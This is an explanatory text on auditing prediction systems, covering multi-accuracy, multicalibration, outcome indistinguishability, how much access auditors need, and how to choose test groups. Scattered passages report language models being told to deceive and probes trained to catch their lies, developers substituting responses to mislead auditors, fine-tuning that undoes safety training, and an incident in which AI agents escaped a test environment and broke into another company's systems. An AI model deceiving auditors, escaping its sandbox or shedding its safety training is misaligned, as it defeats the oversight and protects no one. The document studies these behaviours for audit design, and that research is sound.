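Rankings call for multicalibration over the groups whose members compete. In *Learning from Outcomes*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues consider a university that ranks applicants by their probability of graduating within four years and admits the top 1,000. Everyone's rank depends on everyone else's score, so an error in one group displaces people in another. A predictor could satisfy calibrated multi-accuracy and still rank all the members of one group in reverse order. Multicalibration requires more than a correct order, since halving every score would violate it without changing anyone's rank. The auditor can allow for this by first recalibrating all scores with a single increasing function. If a group still fails multicalibration, its members share scores with people from other groups whose chances of graduating are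 different.

When people read the probability itself, the auditor should also require multicalibration. A patient in group A who hears "40%" has a risk of 70%, although 40% is correct on average for everyone who hears it. Even with multicalibration, the number may be only as specific as the groups in the class, because a clinic could pass by giving every member of a group that group's average instead of a personal risk.

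## How much access to the system does an auditor need?

The audits described so far need only a file of cases, predictions and outcomes. Many auditors also want to run their own cases through the system or inspect its code and internal workings. Companies resist this to protect trade secrets and personal data. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim the audit tests.

### Real and simulated outcomes

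In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Yona describe an audit as a guessing game. A medical board wants to check a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened or a simulated draw, in which a patient with a prediction of 0.7 survives with probability 0.7. The program passes if the board can't tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

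Suppose the board applies a fixed procedure A, called a distinguisher, that returns 1 or 0 for each file and outcome. Let y be the real outcome and ỹ the simulated one. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers when

|P[A(x, y) = 1] − P[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε for every A in the class.

It doesn't matter what the board takes a 1 to mean, because only the difference between the two probabilities counts. The definition has four versions, depending on what the board can see:

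- **No access:** the board gets the file and the outcome, but not the prediction.
- **Sample access:** the board also gets the program's prediction for that patient.
- **Oracle access:** the board can also ask for the program's prediction for any other patient, real or invented.
- **Code access:** the board can read the program itself.

A board that studies many files together can do better than one that sees a single file, but only up to a limit. With oracle access, if no distinguisher of a given size gains more than 0.0001 on one file, none of that size gains more than 0.01 on 100 files together.

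### Why a log is enough for multi-accuracy

Without access to predictions, the board's game is a multi-accuracy audit in disguise. Because an outcome is either 0 or 1, we can write

A(x, y) = A(x, 0) + y(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)).

The first term does not depend on the outcome, so its average is the same for real and simulated outcomes. Let c(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), which is always −1, 0 or 1. The difference between the two probabilities is then E[c(x)(y − ỹ)], which equals E[c(x)(y − f(x))] because ỹ has average f(x) for each patient. Apart from its sign, this is the value of the multi-accuracy test for c. The board can therefore distinguish real from simulated outcomes by more than ε exactly when the program fails that test at tolerance ε.

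We can also construct a distinguisher from a group. To test group S, let A return 1 if the patient belongs to S and survived. Suppose 10% of patients belong to S, 60% of them survive, and their average predicted chance of survival is 40%. A then returns 1 for 6% of real outcomes and 4% of simulated ones. The difference of 0.02 exactly equals the group's multi-accuracy error, averaged over the whole population. The theorem in *Outcome Indistinguishability* loses some precision in the conversion because it averages errors within each group instead.

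With sample access, the distinguisher can also depend on the prediction, so the board can examine members of a group who received a particular score. This lets the board detect the predictor from the calibration example, which scores half the cases 0.1 and half 0.9 when the true rate is 50% at both scores. A distinguisher that returns 1 when a patient scored 0.1 and survived would return 1 for 25% of real outcomes but only 5% of simulated ones.

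A predictor is multicalibrated if no such distinguisher can tell its simulated outcomes from real ones. To measure a group's multicalibration error as one number, the board can again mark each score plus or minus. The distinguisher returns 1 for group members who survived with a plus score or died with a minus score. The board then compares how often it returns 1 on real outcomes and on simulated ones. The largest difference that any choice of marks produces is the group's multicalibration error.

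An auditor can therefore check both conditions from a log of cases, predictions and outcomes. Simulating outcomes from the predictions would only add noise. If the true and predicted rates are both 20%, replacing predictions with simulated outcomes doubles the variance of the error, so the auditor needs roughly twice as many cases. A company that refuses to disclose individual scores could still offer simulated outcomes for a multi-accuracy audit, but the auditor would have to trust that the company drew them honestly.

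### What queries add

With oracle access, the board could ask what the program would predict if the same patient were ten years older. It could then check whether predictions are too high for patients whose prediction barely changes. For a fixed program, the answer to this query is a function of the patient's file, so the test is still an average of c(x)(f(x) − y), but the board uses the program to help compute c. Queries therefore widen the range of test functions that an auditor can feasibly compute.

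The board gains no fundamental power from queries it chooses before seeing any file. Suppose it questions the program in advance and summarizes the answers in t bits of notes. For each of the 2^t possible sets of notes, some sample-access distinguisher of the same size has those notes built in. A predictor that withstands all of these distinguishers also withstands the board. The extra power of query access comes from queries that depend on the case at hand.

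This power makes it much harder to build a predictor that passes. The table gives upper bounds on the size a predictor needs, in elementary operations, omitting constants. The largest distinguisher has size s and makes at most q queries, and a patient's file has d bits. The last row is for distinguishers whose size is a fixed power of the combined length of the file and the code.

| Access | What the predictor has to withstand | Size that is enough |
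|---|---|---|
| None | Multi-accuracy tests | s/ε² |
| Sample | Multicalibration tests | s/ε² |
| Oracle | Tests that use the predictor's answers on other cases | s × q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code | Tests that analyse the predictor's code | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

The bounds hold no matter how complicated the true rates are. They come from a repair loop like Multiaccuracy Boost that starts by predicting one half for everyone. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least 3ε²/4. The error starts at 1/4 or less, so the loop makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 when ε is 0.1.

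Without queries, each correction adds one more piece to the predictor. With queries, each correction includes a distinguisher that calls the current predictor q times, so the correction contains q copies of everything built so far. With ten queries per correction, 33 rounds could multiply the predictor's size by about 10^33.

### Using easy answers to check hard ones

A cleverer construction can't always avoid this growth. Dwork and her co-authors prove this with an artificial prediction problem in which an auditor uses the predictor's answers on easier cases to check its answers on harder ones.

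The problem involves cliques, which are sets of people in a network who all know each other. Each case consists of a network of n people and a clique size k, and the outcome is a yes-or-no fact about the number of cliques of that size. The audit then works as follows:

1. For the smallest clique size, the auditor counts the cliques directly and checks whether the outcome fits. A predictor that passes must be right on nearly all of these cases.
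2. For cliques of size k, the auditor looks at each person's acquaintances. Any clique of size k − 1 among them becomes a clique of size k when that person joins it.
3. The auditor uses the predictor to find the number of smaller cliques among each person's acquaintances, adds up the n numbers and divides by k, because the sum includes each clique k times.
4. The auditor checks whether the outcome fits this count. If the predictor passes, it must be right on nearly all cases of size k as well, so the auditor can use it for size k + 1.

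The predictor gives only yes-or-no answers, so the auditor needs several queries to reconstruct a count. The predictor may also be wrong on a few networks, including the one the auditor is asking about. To guard against this, the auditor converts each question into several questions about random networks, where most answers are right, and combines the results.

A predictor that passes at every size can in effect count the largest cliques. Each of the auditor's tests takes about n³ steps, but researchers believe that counting cliques of size k takes a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k. Doubling the network multiplies the auditor's work by about eight. For cliques of 30 people, it multiplies the work of a predictor that passes every test by at least a million, if the fastest known algorithms are essentially the best possible.

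*Outcome Indistinguishability* also contains a version with a milder assumption, that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast algorithm, even one that uses randomness. But this version uses a less natural example, in which the true outcomes may take exponential time to compute and the tolerance shrinks as the files get longer.

The paper presents these results as the first scientific grounds for the political argument that auditors should be able to query risk-prediction systems. The results show that a log can't always replace queries. But the theorem is about how complex a predictor must be to pass certain tests, not how many more faults auditors would find in real credit or medical models. Loan defaults are unlikely to have the layered structure that makes the clique tests work. The proof also uses a very strict tolerance, 1/(100m) for m clique sizes, so it doesn't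 apply to an audit with a tolerance of 0.02.

### Wrong models that pass every feasible test

Some errors are undetectable even with access to the code. If every outcome is certain but follows a hidden pattern that looks like coin tosses to any efficient test, a program can pass by predicting one half for everyone. Reading the code won't help the board find the pattern, because the code only outputs a constant.

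Dwork and her co-authors warn that their algorithms can therefore produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose. Passing an audit at any of the four levels justifies the claim that the predictions fit the evidence as far as the tests can detect, but not that the program has found the true probabilities.

### How much access helped in experiments

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the value of access for three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's work. They varied the information each probe received, the amount of data and the probe's size, and ran every combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the system's output. Higher levels added the raw scores or probabilities behind the output, then the intermediate numbers computed by the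 system's hidden layers, called activations, starting with the layer nearest the output.

The task closest to a multi-accuracy audit was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five input features. The probes that estimated the gap saw 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More access reduced the average error of the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10.

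This is expected because the fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the system's outputs. An auditor with enough queries could estimate it by subtracting one average from the other, without a probe. A multi-accuracy test is also an average that involves nothing internal to the system, so internal access should add little there too, although the study did not test this.

Access mattered much more for detecting substituted responses, where a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that resembled the original but for which the classifier made the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random substituted response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

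With predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters the probe had, because a "yes" or "no" doesn't show which input produced it. On average, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

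For the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The replies came from an existing collection in which the models were told either to be truthful or to deceive when judging whether statements were true. A false answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered correctly when not told to deceive. The probes' input did not include the instructions.

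The first available hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for missing access. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that probes achieved with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.98. The benefit of access also depended on the model. From the text of the reply alone, AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma might require too little access to Mistral.

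But the probes detected one kind of lie far better than others. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 for that kind and 0.67 for the others. In one test, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. AUROC for these lies was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing, and using hidden layers made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. An auditor who relied on the 0.98 figure would trust the method far too much.

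These figures come from controlled experiments where the researchers knew the right answers and could use them to train the probes. Real auditors rarely have such labels for lies or substituted responses. Two of the tasks also used very small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for commercial systems. The conclusion that the right level of access depends on the task is more secure, because the three tasks gave such different results.

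### The dispute over black-box access

In this dispute, black-box access includes the right to submit queries. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the system's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that modern systems have far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor may happen to find an input that triggers a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule failures out without further assumptions. With access to the weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would bring the system closer to failure. At the time, researchers had developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by using this kind of calculation on open models.

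Internal access can also provide evidence that something is absent. For example, an auditor may worry that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Even after thousands of neutral answers, the next one could be biased. If the auditor can't tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user has mentioned being liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against this kind of bias. An auditor who can train the model further can also reveal abilities that its developer suppressed but didn't remove, since training on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a language model's safety training.

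Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people labelled the training data, for example, knows which biases to look for. To limit leaks, a company could let auditors run their analyses on its servers without letting them copy the weights, or invite them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

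Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and a workable starting point. They point out that an auditor can learn how the finished system behaves by querying it, but not from access to the training data, the training procedure or the architecture, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently.

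Black-box access also has practical advantages. It exposes fewer trade secrets and lets auditors try out situations that have not yet occurred. Auditors can also use the same test for many systems and repeat it after each update. An audit that depends on the details of each system would be hard to apply across an industry.

Cen and Alur add a method for deciding when auditors need more than black-box access. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps a starting presumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor states the requirement, chooses the presumption and an acceptable error rate, and works out what evidence could overturn the presumption. If black-box access can't supply that evidence, the auditor has a specific reason to ask for more access.

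The auditor's presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 multi-accuracy tests with a tolerance of 0.04 on only 500 cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error is about 0.21. If the largest sample average is 0.10, the true value could be well below the tolerance or far above it, so the system passes if the auditor presumes it compliant and fails if the auditor presumes it non-compliant. With 53,000 cases, the margin shrinks to 0.02, and a system with a sample average of 0.10 would fail under either presumption.

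A company that is presumed compliant therefore has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Cen and Alur find this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough data for statistical significance but do not specify which presumption the audit should test. A statistically significant result can only count against a presumption, so if the tool is presumed fair and is fair, no amount of data will produce the result the rules seem to require.

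The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot establish a developer's intentions or explain a decision to the person it harmed, and Casper and colleagues accept that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. They disagree mainly about how much access should be normal, in large part because they have different claims in mind.

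Casper and colleagues say that a guarantee requires an additional assumption, and for a claim about averages, a random sample from the audit distribution supplies it. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error without any knowledge of the system's internals. Random sampling is almost useless for a claim about the worst case. If a failure affects one case in a million, a random sample of 53,000 cases has about a 95% chance of containing no example of it. The argument for white-box access is much stronger for these claims, although even full access does not guarantee that the auditor will find the failure.

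The results of a black-box audit are faithful to how the system would behave in practice only if the answers come from the system in use. Cen and Alur go too far when they argue for black-box audits on the grounds that this faithfulness is guaranteed. The later experiments by Cen and co-authors on substituted responses assume a developer who breaks this condition. Defending against such manipulation requires measures beyond the multi-accuracy test itself.

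In practice, auditors may get less access than either side recommends. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

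### Which claims can outputs settle?

The table matches some common claims about AI systems with the least access that an auditor would normally need to test them.

| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Predictions are right on average in every listed group | A file of cases, predictions and outcomes |
| Each score is reliable within every listed group | The same kind of file, usually with more cases |
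| Changing one field of an application leaves the score unchanged | Queries |
| The system does not internally encode an applicant's religion | Activations |
| Further training would not bring back a suppressed ability | Permission to retrain the system |
| The developer did not know about a fault before release | Internal documents |

An auditor can use multi-accuracy to check only whether predictions are accurate on average for each group. Multicalibration also checks this among the members of each group who receive the same score. Neither condition shows whether a system uses a sensitive attribute, because relying heavily on gender may be what makes a predictor multi-accurate. An auditor can detect direct use of gender by submitting queries that change only that field, but the system may still infer gender from other fields.

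Access to documents can help an auditor even when the outputs are easy to observe. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose ranking algorithm around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights could have asked Facebook to justify them, whereas testing the outputs would at most have revealed their effect.

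Queries are useful in a multi-accuracy audit mainly because they let the auditor choose the cases. An auditor with independent records of which past borrowers repaid can submit those cases to the system instead of accepting a file that the company selected. The auditor can't compute errors for invented applicants, because they have no outcomes. With 1,000 test functions and a precision of 0.02, the audit requires about 53,000 queries and no access to the system's internals.

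## Which test functions should an auditor choose?

An auditor who tests every possible group will fail every imperfect system. Kearns and colleagues point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. No developer could have protected that group, because nobody can identify it until the outcomes are known. But an auditor who tests too few groups will miss real harm. For example, if the auditor tests only men and women, a lender who underestimates the risk of urban men can pass.

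*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a way for developers to avoid choosing test functions. The method checks predictions against every subgroup in the dataset and makes no prediction where it can't satisfy the check. An outside auditor can't make the system abstain, so the auditor still has to choose a class of test functions.

### Named groups and their intersections

Indicators of protected groups are a natural first choice because they detect predictions that are too high or too low on average for a group, such as women or people over 60. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 32,000 cases are enough for 14 such tests with a precision of 0.02, and the computing time is negligible. Researchers often use lists of about this length. The experiments in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* used 10 groups for income data, 14 for a medical survey and 13 for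 online comments, grouped by the identities they mention.

Testing intersections of groups reveals errors that cancel out within the larger groups. Facebook's hate speech policy, as ProPublica described it in 2017, also used intersections. It protected any combination of attributes such as race, sex and disability, so black women counted as a separate group. An auditor can also include attributes that aren't protected. Kim and colleagues suggest combining race and gender with two other features, which could reveal, for example, that a lender misjudges self-employed women who rent.

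Group size is the main limit on how many attributes an auditor can combine. If yes-or-no attributes split the population evenly and independently, a combination of five contains about 3% of people and a combination of seven less than 1%. With 1,000 tests and an outcome rate of 20%, the auditor needs about 1,500 people in a group to estimate its mean error to within 0.05. A file of 60,000 cases is therefore large enough for combinations of five attributes but not six.

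### Trees and weighted sums

A decision tree selects attributes and cut-offs using the data. It might show that predictions are too low for borrowers under 27 with two or more credit cards, a group that an auditor would be unlikely to list in advance.

This flexibility requires more data. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about two million trees of depth two whose leaves are each +1 or −1, and about 10^62 of depth five. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking all of them to a precision of 0.02 takes about 91,000 cases at depth two and 736,000 at depth five. Kim and colleagues searched trees of depth five with at most 4,000 people. That was enough to find large errors, but a pass would have been very weak evidence that the predictor was multi-accurate over the whole class.

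Weighted sums of the features detect errors that rise or fall steadily with a feature, such as predictions that become too high as income grows. An auditor can search all such sums quickly, but learns little from them about a logistic regression on the same features, because fitting the model removes these errors from its predictions on the training data.

Weighted sums are more useful as test functions for images and text if the auditor first converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise it. The auditor can't tell from a single pixel whether a face is badly lit, but might be able to tell from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding.

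### Whose embedding?

An auditor with full access could use the numbers that the audited network computes internally as an embedding, but an auditor without it has to get an embedding elsewhere. Kim and colleagues compared the two options on their gender classifier. The outside embedding came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It was trained on the same collection of faces as the classifier, but not to detect gender. The table shows the classification error after audit and repair with each embedding.

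| Embedding | LFW+a: all | Women | Men | PPB: all | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4.1% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Classifier's last layer | 4.9% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Classifier's second-to-last layer | 4.5% | 12.6% | 2.4% | 5.1% | 9.7% | 1.3% |

The autoencoder gave the lowest overall error on both sets of faces and the lowest error for women, while the classifier's own layers did better for men. Kim and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder keeps details such as skin colour because reconstructing the image requires them, whereas a network trained only to detect gender may discard them.

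The overall advantage is weaker than it looks in the table. On PPB, the three error rates correspond to 16, 18 and 21 mistakes among 415 people. On LFW+a, the figures for women and men imply an overall error of 4.9% for the autoencoder, which would equal the last layer's error and exceed the second-to-last layer's.

Stronger evidence comes from *Domino* (2022), a study of methods for finding groups on which a classifier does badly. The researchers built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known problem group. They scored each method by how many of its ten top-ranked cases belonged to that group. For classifiers trained on photographs, general-purpose embeddings beat the classifier's own final layer by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading clue, probably because a network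 retains the clues it uses.

An outside auditor therefore loses little by using a public embedding, and may even gain. Access to internal layers is most likely to help when the auditor suspects that the system relies on a shortcut. However, a public embedding may place two kinds of face close together, in which case no simple function of it will separate them.

A good embedding also doesn't make up for an unsuitable search. On photographs with rare groups or wrong labels, the clustering method in *Domino* got 64% of the top ten right. The four older methods, including the multi-accuracy search by Kim and colleagues, got at most 31% with the same kind of embedding.

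### Scores and rival models

The auditor can also build tests from the prediction itself, such as an indicator for scores between 0.4 and 0.5. These tests detect scores that are correct on average but too extreme or too cautious. Ten such bands add only ten tests, or 140 when combined with 14 groups, though some combinations may contain few people.

A rival model is a cheap way to look for errors that no list anticipates. Suppose the auditor trains a model g on separate data and uses the difference f(x) − g(x) as a test function. Expanding the squares gives

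E[(f(x) − g(x))(f(x) − y)] = ½ (E[(f(x) − y)²] − E[(g(x) − y)²] + E[(f(x) − g(x))²]).

A more accurate rival always produces a positive value, but a less accurate one can too, so a crude model can expose faults in a better one. For example, if the rival's mean squared error is 0.01 higher than the system's and the squared difference between their predictions averages 0.05, the test's value is 0.02.

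The auditor should rescale the difference so that its largest absolute value is 1. For example, when the lender predicts 20% for everyone, a rival model that predicts the true rates of 10% and 30% differs from the lender's model by only 0.1 for each borrower. The test's value is then 0.01 without rescaling and 0.10 with it.

### Expert judgments

None of these tests can detect an error that depends on facts missing from the file. A doctor who has talked to the patient may know some of those facts, so the doctor's judgment can serve as a test function.

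Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a way to find out whether experts know anything that the recorded data leave out. They studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine characteristics such as pulse and haemoglobin. The test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine characteristics.
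2. Count how often the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge turned out to be wrong.
3. Within each pair, swap the two decisions with probability one half and count again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. If the original decisions almost always produce fewer mistakes than the swapped ones, the doctors used information that the nine characteristics don't contain.

Among 1,000 identical pairs, a swap would have added mistakes in 42 and removed them in only 2, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Yet the doctors were right about only 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right about 79%. The doctors admitted nearly everyone who might be in danger, so they admitted many patients unnecessarily but missed only about 1% of those who needed care, compared with 27% for the rule. Doctors can ask, for example, about blood-thinning medication, which raises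 the risk of severe bleeding but isn't part of the score.

The method is limited because identical pairs become rare when the file contains many fields. Alur and colleagues also do not account for the possibility that admitting someone changes the outcome.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relax the first limit by comparing cases that a whole class of models can't tell apart. Among 500 patients with chest X-rays, they found 148 whom eight leading algorithms all flagged as having a collapsed lung. The reported rates imply that 42 of the 148 did not have the condition. One radiologist cleared 35 of the 148, and 18 of those 35 did not have it. Of the 113 patients the radiologist flagged, 24 did not have it. An auditor who used this radiologist's judgment as a test function would have found a pattern in the algorithms' errors.

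The paper reports that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this subset, but that result depends on its measure, a correlation that is zero for anyone who flags every patient. The radiologist just described also missed 17 true cases, and was therefore right about 107 of the 148 patients, only one more than the algorithms. The true diagnosis was a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the radiologists' agreement with it may reflect shared habits.

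A second experiment used a much larger class of test functions, trees of depth five. People looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether each team had escaped from a puzzle room. A predictor built so that no tree in this class could improve it was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Among photographs with similar predictor scores, people's guesses still helped predict whether a team had escaped.

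Such tests mainly require experts' time. The experts should record their judgments before the outcome is known and without seeing the system's score. To estimate the system's mean error to within 0.05 on patients whom the expert cleared, the auditor needs about 520 of them if the outcome rate is 20%. A violation may occur because the system never received the relevant fact, so it doesn't necessarily mean the developer was careless. The remedy may be to add a field to the record or to let the doctor override the score.

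### When nobody recorded the group

Many lenders and hospitals don't record ethnicity or disability, and privacy law may restrict access where they do. An auditor can then use a proxy, which guesses membership from other data. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove a limit on how far this can mislead. Let g be 1 for true members of the group and ĝ be 1 for people the proxy places in it. Let r be the share of the population that the proxy misclassifies, measured on a separate dataset with group labels, and let MSE be the predictor's mean squared error. Then

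|E[g(f(x) − y)]| ≤ |E[ĝ(f(x) − y)]| + min(r, √(r × MSE)).

The two tests differ only for people the proxy misclassifies. Each prediction error is at most 1 in size, so the tests' values differ by at most r, the fraction of people misclassified. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the difference to √(r · MSE), which is tighter when MSE is smaller than r. For example, if the proxy's test has a value of 0.005 and the proxy misclassifies 1% of people, the true group's test has a value of at most 0.015.

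The auditor has to compare a proxy's error rate with the size of the group. A useless proxy that places nobody in the group has an error rate equal to the group's share of the population, which is only 1% for a group that makes up 1% of people. In that case, the bound shows only that the group's value can't exceed its share, which was already obvious.

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on census data from California and on 127,118 chest X-rays, after hiding race, sex or both. In the income prediction task, their proxy for whether someone was a black woman misclassified 2.7% of people, while the proxy for white women misclassified 12.2%. Sex was easier to infer in the task of predicting public health insurance, because one field recorded whether a person had given birth in the past year.

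The main results concern multicalibration. For decision trees, repairs based on the proxy groups lowered the upper bound on the worst violation from 0.21 to 0.13 for income, from 0.25 to 0.09 for insurance and from 0.42 to 0.13 for X-rays. Two stronger X-ray models had violations of only about 0.03 for the proxy groups but upper bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, so most of the remaining uncertainty came from the proxies. Repairing the predictor can't remove much of that uncertainty. For multi-accuracy, every model already did well on both the true and proxy groups, so the experiments don't show whether repairs would help.

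At a tolerance of 0.02, an auditor can certify very few groups with proxies like these. An auditor can do better by using the probability of membership as a graded test function. This gives the same value as testing the true group if membership adds no information about the outcome once x is known. But nobody can check this assumption without the missing labels, and it fails if members face disadvantages that the file doesn't record.

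Asking people directly is usually better if enough of them answer. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) includes groups with as few as 25 labelled test cases. With an outcome rate of 20%, the mean error in such a group is uncertain by about ±0.16, which is too much for a certificate.

### Groups found by an algorithm

Sometimes the data are complete but nobody knows which groups to test. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to define them and had no guidelines. Definitions also changed when laws or company policies did. This is one reason MCGrad takes only a list of features and uses decision trees to find the groups. Because the trees also receive the previous prediction, a single tree can pick out people of a certain age in a certain country whose predictions fall in a certain range.

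Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models that together make more than a million predictions per second, so speed matters. In a test with 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and 1,300 for another method, both of which need a list of groups. MCGrad's time doesn't depend on the number of groups.

MCGrad also reduced the worst violation on short lists of predefined groups by an average of 54% across 11 public datasets, without being given the lists. The two methods that received the lists achieved 51% and 36%. But MCGrad was the best method on only 5 of the 11 datasets, so having the lists still helped in some cases.

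These figures don't show that learned groups can replace named ones. According to *Measuring Multi-Calibration*, the worst-violation measure concentrates on the largest groups until they are well calibrated. Training has a similar bias toward large groups. Correcting a mean error of 0.20 in a group containing 1% of people lowers the mean squared error by 0.0004, while correcting a mean error of 0.03 in half the population lowers it by 0.00045. A search guided by the loss will therefore correct the larger group first, although the smaller group has a much larger mean error.

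Somebody also has to choose the features. If disability isn't among them, the trees can identify disabled people only through other fields. A learned group may also be hard to discuss in public, because it may be defined by several unrelated conditions with odd cut-offs. The method in *Domino* attaches a phrase to each group it finds in photographs, but its first choice of phrase was correct in only 35% to 41% of the settings.

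An auditor should test the groups named by law or by affected people, however weak the statistical signal. Equality law protects certain attributes for reasons that no dataset contains, and a patient who was turned away can point out a harm that an engineer would not think of. The auditor should report each of these groups' results separately, with its margin of uncertainty, and use learned groups to look for errors that nobody named.

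### Who chooses, and who knows the choice?

It seems best for the regulator to set a minimum list of test functions, the auditor to choose the rest, and outsiders to have a way to add more. A developer knows the data best but has an interest in leaving out groups on which the system fails. A regulator's minimum list can make audits comparable, but the regulator will know less about each application. Affected people know the harms but may not have the data or the time to turn them into tests.

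In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) designed a bounty scheme modelled on the rewards that software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Participants submit a group and a model that performs better on that group than the current system does. The organiser checks the improvement on data that participants haven't seen. If the improvement holds, the organiser updates the system to use the new model for that group and pays the participant in proportion to the group's size times the improvement. The organiser can calculate an upper limit on total payments in advance. The researchers tested the scheme in an undergraduate class.

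Participants have to supply a better model because a high error rate alone proves little. For example, nobody can reliably recognise a face that is mostly covered. In a multi-accuracy audit, participants only have to supply the group, because if its mean error isn't zero, shifting the predictions for its members improves them.

Bounties have weaknesses too. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that their method can't detect a problem if the data omit the relevant people or features. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), critics have warned that bounties may neglect the concerns of queer people because they are a minority, and may expose participants to privacy violations. An auditor should therefore accept submissions from organisations as well as individuals, and not rely on volunteers to cover every group.

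If the auditor publishes the class of test functions before the audit, people can object to omissions and the developer knows what the system has to achieve. But the developer can also correct errors on the listed groups and ignore everything else.

The auditor can discourage this by keeping part of the class secret. A company should be able to know the standard it is judged by, so the auditor should publish the rules that generate the tests, such as the attributes, the maximum depth and the tolerance, and keep only the selection of tests secret. The auditor should deposit the secret list with a third party before seeing any errors. Otherwise the company could suspect that the auditor picked the groups after looking at the results. Once the auditor reports the result of a secret test, the company can train on it, so the next audit needs new ones.

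### From a list of harms to a function class

Suppose a hospital plans to use a model that predicts whether a discharged patient will return as an emergency within 30 days. Nurses would call every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%. The model has run for a year without influencing anyone's care, and the auditor has records of 80,000 discharges. One patient in five returned.

1. List the harms and who would suffer them. Patients' organisations worry that the model underestimates the risk for people who live alone or speak little English, so that nobody calls them. Nurses worry about wasted calls to patients whose risk it overestimates.
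2. Find the attributes that describe these people. The file contains sex (2 values), age band (4), language (2), living situation (3) and whether the patient was in hospital during the previous year (2). It doesn't contain ethnicity.
3. Divide the data. The auditor uses 20,000 cases to search for patterns and keeps 60,000 for the final tests.
4. Work out the smallest group that the data can support. With 1,000 tests, a margin of 0.05 on the mean error takes about 1,500 members, or 2.5% of the test cases.
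5. Choose the depth of the intersections. There are 13 groups with one attribute, 66 with two and 164 with three. Groups with three attributes have about 3,700 members on average. Groups with four would average only 1,500, so many would be too small, and the auditor stops at three.
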